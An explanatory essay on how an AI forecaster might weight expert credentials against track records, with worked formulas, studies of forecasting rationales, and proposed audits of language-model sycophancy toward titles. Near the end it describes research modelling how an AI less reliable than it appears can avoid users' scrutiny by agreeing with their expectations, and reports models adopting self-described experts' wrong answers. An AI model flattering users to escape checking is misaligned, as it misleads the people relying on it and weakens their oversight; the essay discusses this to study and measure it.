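An AI can give a meteorologist's forecast for tomorrow a provisional weight without waiting for a season of scores, then correct that weight as results arrive. A credential can help set the first weight because it places the meteorologist in a group, and the group's past accuracy is a reasonable estimate of one member's accuracy until the AI has better evidence.

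The procedure below is an inference from the research, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. Parts of it resemble the SAGE team's shift from psychological tests to past scores, the separate corrections that Satopää and colleagues made for each self-rating group, and Cooke's test-based weights.

### How the record replaces the credential

Once an AI has scored some of a person's forecasts, it has two estimates of their skill: their own record and the average for people with the same credential. It can combine the two with this formula:

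share of weight on the record = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Here t is the spread of skill among people with the credential, s is how much one person's score varies from question to question, and n is the number of scored questions. The group average gets the rest of the weight. This is the earlier formula for two forecasters with unrelated errors, applied to the person's record and the group average. The record's expected squared error is s²/n, which shrinks as more questions resolve, while the group average's stays at t².

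Suppose t is 0.05 and s is 0.25, in Brier units on the scale from 0 to 1. The record then gets half the weight at 25 questions and 80% at 100. These figures are illustrative, and an AI with enough data can estimate its own. For example, suppose 40 former ambassadors have each answered 25 questions, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.07. The total variance is then 0.0049, of which luck accounts for 0.25²/25, or 0.0025. The remaining 0.0024 is the variance in skill, so t is about 0.05.

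Now suppose that another former ambassador joins the panel, and the AI has confirmed his old post. In its data, former ambassadors have scored 0.01 better than the panel's average on the same questions. His own forecasts turn out to be mediocre, at 0.03 worse than average. To turn skill into a weight, assume that a typical panelist's squared distance from the best possible probability averages 0.10, and that the panelists' errors are independent. Each person's weight is then proportional to one divided by their own figure:

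| Scored questions | Share of weight on his record | Estimated skill, compared with the average | His weight (typical panelist = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.010 better | 1.11 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.001 worse | 0.99 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.010 worse | 0.91 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.022 worse | 0.82 |

His title gives him a small initial advantage, which about nine questions can cancel. The formula is rightly conservative before then, because luck alone would typically move the average of ten scores by 0.08 in either direction.

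The change in weight barely affects the final forecast. If he says 70% and four typical panelists say 45%, the combined forecast is 50.4% with his first weight and 49.3% with his last. A developer with no data on former ambassadors could start him at a weight of 1 and lose almost no accuracy.

The right weight for a real record may grow faster or more slowly than this. The share in the formula is also the expected correlation between two separate records of n questions each. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, records of about 21 questions had a correlation of 0.74, which implies that a record should get half the weight after only about seven questions. But their sample included forecasters of all kinds, and people who share a credential may differ less in skill. Skill also changes between seasons, so old records should count for less than recent ones. Questions that depend on the same event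 should count as fewer questions, because a single judgment about a war, for example, may determine whether ten forecasts about it are right.

### Four situations

How much the credential matters depends on what else the AI can learn about the person. The weights below are rough judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections:

| What the AI has | Weight for the credentialed forecaster | Compared with |
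|---|---|---|
| A track record | Set by the formula | A typical panelist at 1 |
| No record, but time for test questions | About 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the answers | A typical panelist at 1 |
| Neither, but the field gives good feedback | 2 or more | Someone outside the field at 1 |
| Neither, and the field gives poor feedback | About 1 | Another well-informed person at 1 |

A predictor's credential matters mainly during the first few dozen questions of a track record. The man in the ceasefire case has answered about 300, so his record gets 92% of the weight. If he scored 0.06 better than average on them, his predictions should get a weight of about 2.2.

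Ten test questions are much weaker evidence, so weights based on them should move partway back towards equality. In the earlier truck example, moving halfway changes the three experts' weights from 62%, 38% and 0% to roughly 48%, 36% and 17%. On a scale where equal weighting gives each expert 1, these are 1.4, 1.1 and 0.5. Halfway is a guess, and an organiser with more test questions could move the weights back less.

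An expert's weight can be much higher in a field with good feedback. A meteorologist whose errors are typically half as large as a neighbour's should get four times the neighbour's weight. But if the meteorologist says 90%, 19 neighbours each say 30%, and the AI treats the neighbours as independent, the weighted average is still only 40%. If the neighbours' errors have a correlation of 0.6, all 19 count as about 1.6 independent neighbours, and the forecast rises to 73%. An AI that gives experts extra weight also has to estimate how correlated everyone else's errors are. It should also check that the experts' feedback was on the same task as the forecast, which it wasn't for the doctors who estimated the chance of pneumonia.

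In a field with poor feedback, a forecaster with an expert title merits about the same weight as any other well-informed person. A title that closely matches the question may justify a little more. Taken at face value, the lead of the career nuclear specialists whom Tetlock and colleagues studied would support a weight of at least 1.7, but the sample was small, so about 1.3 seems safer.

The ceasefire specialist belongs in this last group unless she agrees to answer test questions. If her 70% gets a weight of 1 and the 40% from the man with the track record gets 2.2, the combined forecast is 49%. Including the crowd's 45% would lower it further.

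### What platforms and official guidance do

Public forecasting platforms go further and ignore titles. Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*. The site's Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A separate forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, weights people by past performance and pushes the result closer to 0% or 100%, according to *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. As these pages describe them, neither method uses credentials.

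Platforms can do this because they collect so many forecasts. Another post on the same forum, *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, observes that nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions and need that many to identify the best forecasters. With the illustrative figures above, a 30-question record would get 55% of the weight. An AI in a single conversation can't simply copy Metaculus, because it has no such record.

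Official guidance on expert elicitation covers the opposite case, in which an agency has a few specialists and no scored forecasts. Under the European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance, the organiser invites people based on their expertise and then has three ways to combine their judgments. The experts can discuss the question until they agree on what an impartial observer would believe, or the organiser can use Cooke's weights or run a Delphi exercise with equal weights, as Rowe and Wright advise.

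So neither approach gives an estimate extra weight merely because it came from a professor. But the agencies do rely on credentials when they choose the panel. An AI that helps assemble a panel could reserve a few places for people like the dispatcher, who have direct experience but no title.

### Facts first, then the number

A specialist's message usually contains both a probability and some reasons for it, and the AI should deal with the reasons first.

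Suppose the AI puts the chance of a ceasefire at 40% before it reads the specialist's message. She says 70% and mentions that envoys from both governments met last week. The AI had missed the meeting, but it finds two independent reports of it. If such meetings are 1.5 times as likely when a ceasefire is coming as when one isn't, the AI's forecast rises to 50%.

That leaves a 20-point gap between the AI's forecast and hers. The weight she deserves now applies only to this gap. With a λ of 0.1, the final forecast is 52%.

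When forecasts come with reasons, λ should also be smaller than one estimated from forecasts without them. Those forecasts were informative partly because the forecasters knew about things like meetings between envoys. Once the AI has those facts, the forecast adds less information.

The AI can find out how much the envoys' meeting affected the specialist's forecast by asking what she would have said if they hadn't met. If she answers 60%, the meeting accounts for only 10 of the 30 points between her 70% and the AI's original 40%. The other 20 may come from another fact that the AI can check, or she may overestimate how often wars end.

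### What written reasons reveal about accuracy

A forecaster's reasons also contain clues about the forecaster, even when the AI can't check the facts. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of how forecasters' language relates to their skill. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, then used software to look for two habits in rationales, the short explanations that people write for their forecasts.

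One habit is using a comparison class, which means asking how often similar events have happened. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another took a first step toward a base rate by noting that the last comparable launch had been in 2017. The other habit is weighing considerations that point in different directions. Forecasters who do this tend to use the word "however."

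In 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project, using comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.32, and weighing conflicting considerations correlated at 0.28. Among 485 paid forecasters in a later tournament, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20. Some of the difference may come from the project's superforecasters, who had training and teammates as well as skill.

For one year, the project's forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that these answers had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of what the forecasters wrote. Claiming to use a good method was therefore a weaker sign of accuracy than visibly using one, and an AI that has the forecasters' text doesn't need their claims about method.

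Language models can look for many more habits at once. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had GPT-4o score 55,463 of the project's rationales for 60 patterns, for about $400 in total. A statistical model then combined the scores into one measure of quality and predicted accuracy on questions or forecasters it hadn't seen. The measure correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Averaged over at least ten rationales, it correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy. Of two forecasters picked at random, the one with the better rationales would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

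Forecasts tended to be more accurate when their rationales matched their probabilities and took account of the time left, and less accurate when the rationales showed oversimplification, extreme confidence or a search for only supporting evidence. The researchers had also expected signs of advanced domain expertise to be associated with accuracy. But when they put all the patterns into one regression, those signs added almost nothing to predictions of accuracy, either for single forecasts or for forecasters. Knowledge may still have helped, since people who know a subject may also cite more facts, which the regression counted separately.

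The measure was better at identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Forecasts whose rationales scored in the lowest ninth had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the recent crowd's median, while those in the third ninth were only 0.04 worse. Above that, better rationales went with only slightly better forecasts. An AI should cut the weight of a forecast with a very poor rationale, but shouldn't add much for an impressive one. Keeping only the forecasts with the best individual rationales barely improved the median forecast, and choosing people by the average quality of their rationales worked better.

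A track record was still the best sign of a person's skill. Accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the quality of rationales. The 0.70 is higher than the season-to-season correlations in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, perhaps because this score also rewarded people for answering more questions. But the AI can read a rationale immediately, while a track record takes weeks or months to build.

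People who read the same kind of rationales gave too much credit for length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of word count but only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, and word count was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a separate experiment with questions from 2025, though, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the AI-based measure did (0.19 versus 0.16). If an AI used rationales to set weights, people would have a reason to have chatbots write better ones, and rationales might then become a weaker signal of accuracy.

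### When the expert is the user

The specialist may be asking the AI for advice instead of sitting on a panel. In that case, the AI can acknowledge her background in a sentence and then ask about things that could change the forecast. Has she seen anything that isn't in the news? How many truces in this war has she followed closely, and how many lasted? Did she settle on 70% before or after reading another AI's forecast? By asking, the AI recognizes that she may know more than it does, without having to accept her number.

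The AI should then show how it reached its answer. It might tell her that its forecast was 40% before her message, that the envoys' meeting raised it to 50%, and that her own judgment raised it to 52%. If she thinks her judgment should count for more than two points, she can explain what the AI is missing or offer past forecasts for it to score.

The developer should get these figures from separate runs, not from the model's account of its reasoning. The first run gives the model only the question, the second adds the facts from her message, and the third includes the whole message. Repeating the third run without her job title shows how much the title contributed.

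The model may also accept a claim about evidence as readily as the evidence itself. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user told the models that a lookup tool had returned a certain answer, most of them shifted their answers nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. If the specialist says that a forecasting site ranks her in its top 1%, the AI should look up the ranking before treating it as a track record.

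Questions about war may need more care than most. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. The paper itself develops a mathematical model of why an AI might lean towards what users expect. If users check surprising answers more often, an AI that is less reliable than it appears can avoid scrutiny by staying close to their expectations. A specialist who double-checks the AI only when it disagrees with her therefore rewards agreement. The AI could help by giving her the strongest evidence against its forecast even when that forecast is close to hers.

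### Swapping the credential

A developer can measure how much a model responds to titles by changing only the title. Existing tests do parts of this with multiple-choice questions. *PARROT* (2025) runs 1,302 questions with and without a confident expert's claim for a wrong answer, which measures the combined effect of the opinion, the confidence and the title but can't separate them. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) keeps the question and the suggested answer fixed but varies how the suggestion is presented, from a neutral prompt to the view of an attending physician or senior economist. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) replaces a professor who specialises in the topic with a stranger in the next seat. It words each version in two ways, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing, and also tests cases where each person gives the correct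 answer.

An AI forecaster should give weight to a predictor's stated expertise only when it is relevant to the question. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise had little effect, but Joswin and colleagues point out that Wang's test paired expertise levels and subjects at random, so a novice in statistics might give an opinion on quantum computing. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore compares users with related expertise, unrelated expertise and none. The experts in Wang's test were also the users, and a model may discount a title that anyone could type.

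For forecasts, the audit could work as follows:

1. Collect about 200 forecasting questions, and record the model's probability for each before it sees any advice.
2. Add a human forecast with its reasons, some above the model's own probability and some below.
3. Repeat each prompt with no label, a relevant title, an irrelevant title and a self-rating. Attribute the forecast to the user in half of the prompts and to a third person in the rest.
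4. For each label, calculate λ, the fraction of the distance that the model moves towards the human forecast.
5. Compare the differences in λ with those that scored data support.

The first four steps don't require outcomes, so a developer could finish them in a day. The fifth needs past forecasts from people with and without the credential, and the model's own forecasts on the same questions. The earlier regression formula then gives the best λ for each group.

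Suppose the best λ is 0.20 for people without the title and 0.22 for people with it. If a human forecast is 25 points above the model's, the title should add half a point to the model's updated forecast. A model that goes from 50% to 55% when the words "regional specialist" appear has added five points, which is ten times too many. If the best λ were 0.40 for people with the title, the same five points would be correct. An audit therefore can't show whether a model is biased by measuring only the shift.

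A single average can also hide opposite errors. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* criticises studies that report only how often a model changes its answer, because a change may be for better or worse and depends on whether the model was right to begin with. In a forecasting audit, the developer should report separately how far the model moves towards forecasts that proved better than its own and how far it moves towards those that proved worse.

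If the model overreacts to titles, the simplest fix is to leave them out of its prompts. Retraining it to resist titles is riskier, because it may learn to ignore people's input altogether. In tests by Shapira and colleagues where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a credible source's answer 98% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 only 27%. Opus 5 would look better in an audit that counted only deference to mistaken users, but it also missed more good corrections. The audit should therefore include some messages with a new fact that the model can check, and the forecast should move by about the same amount whether a professor or a truck driver reports it.
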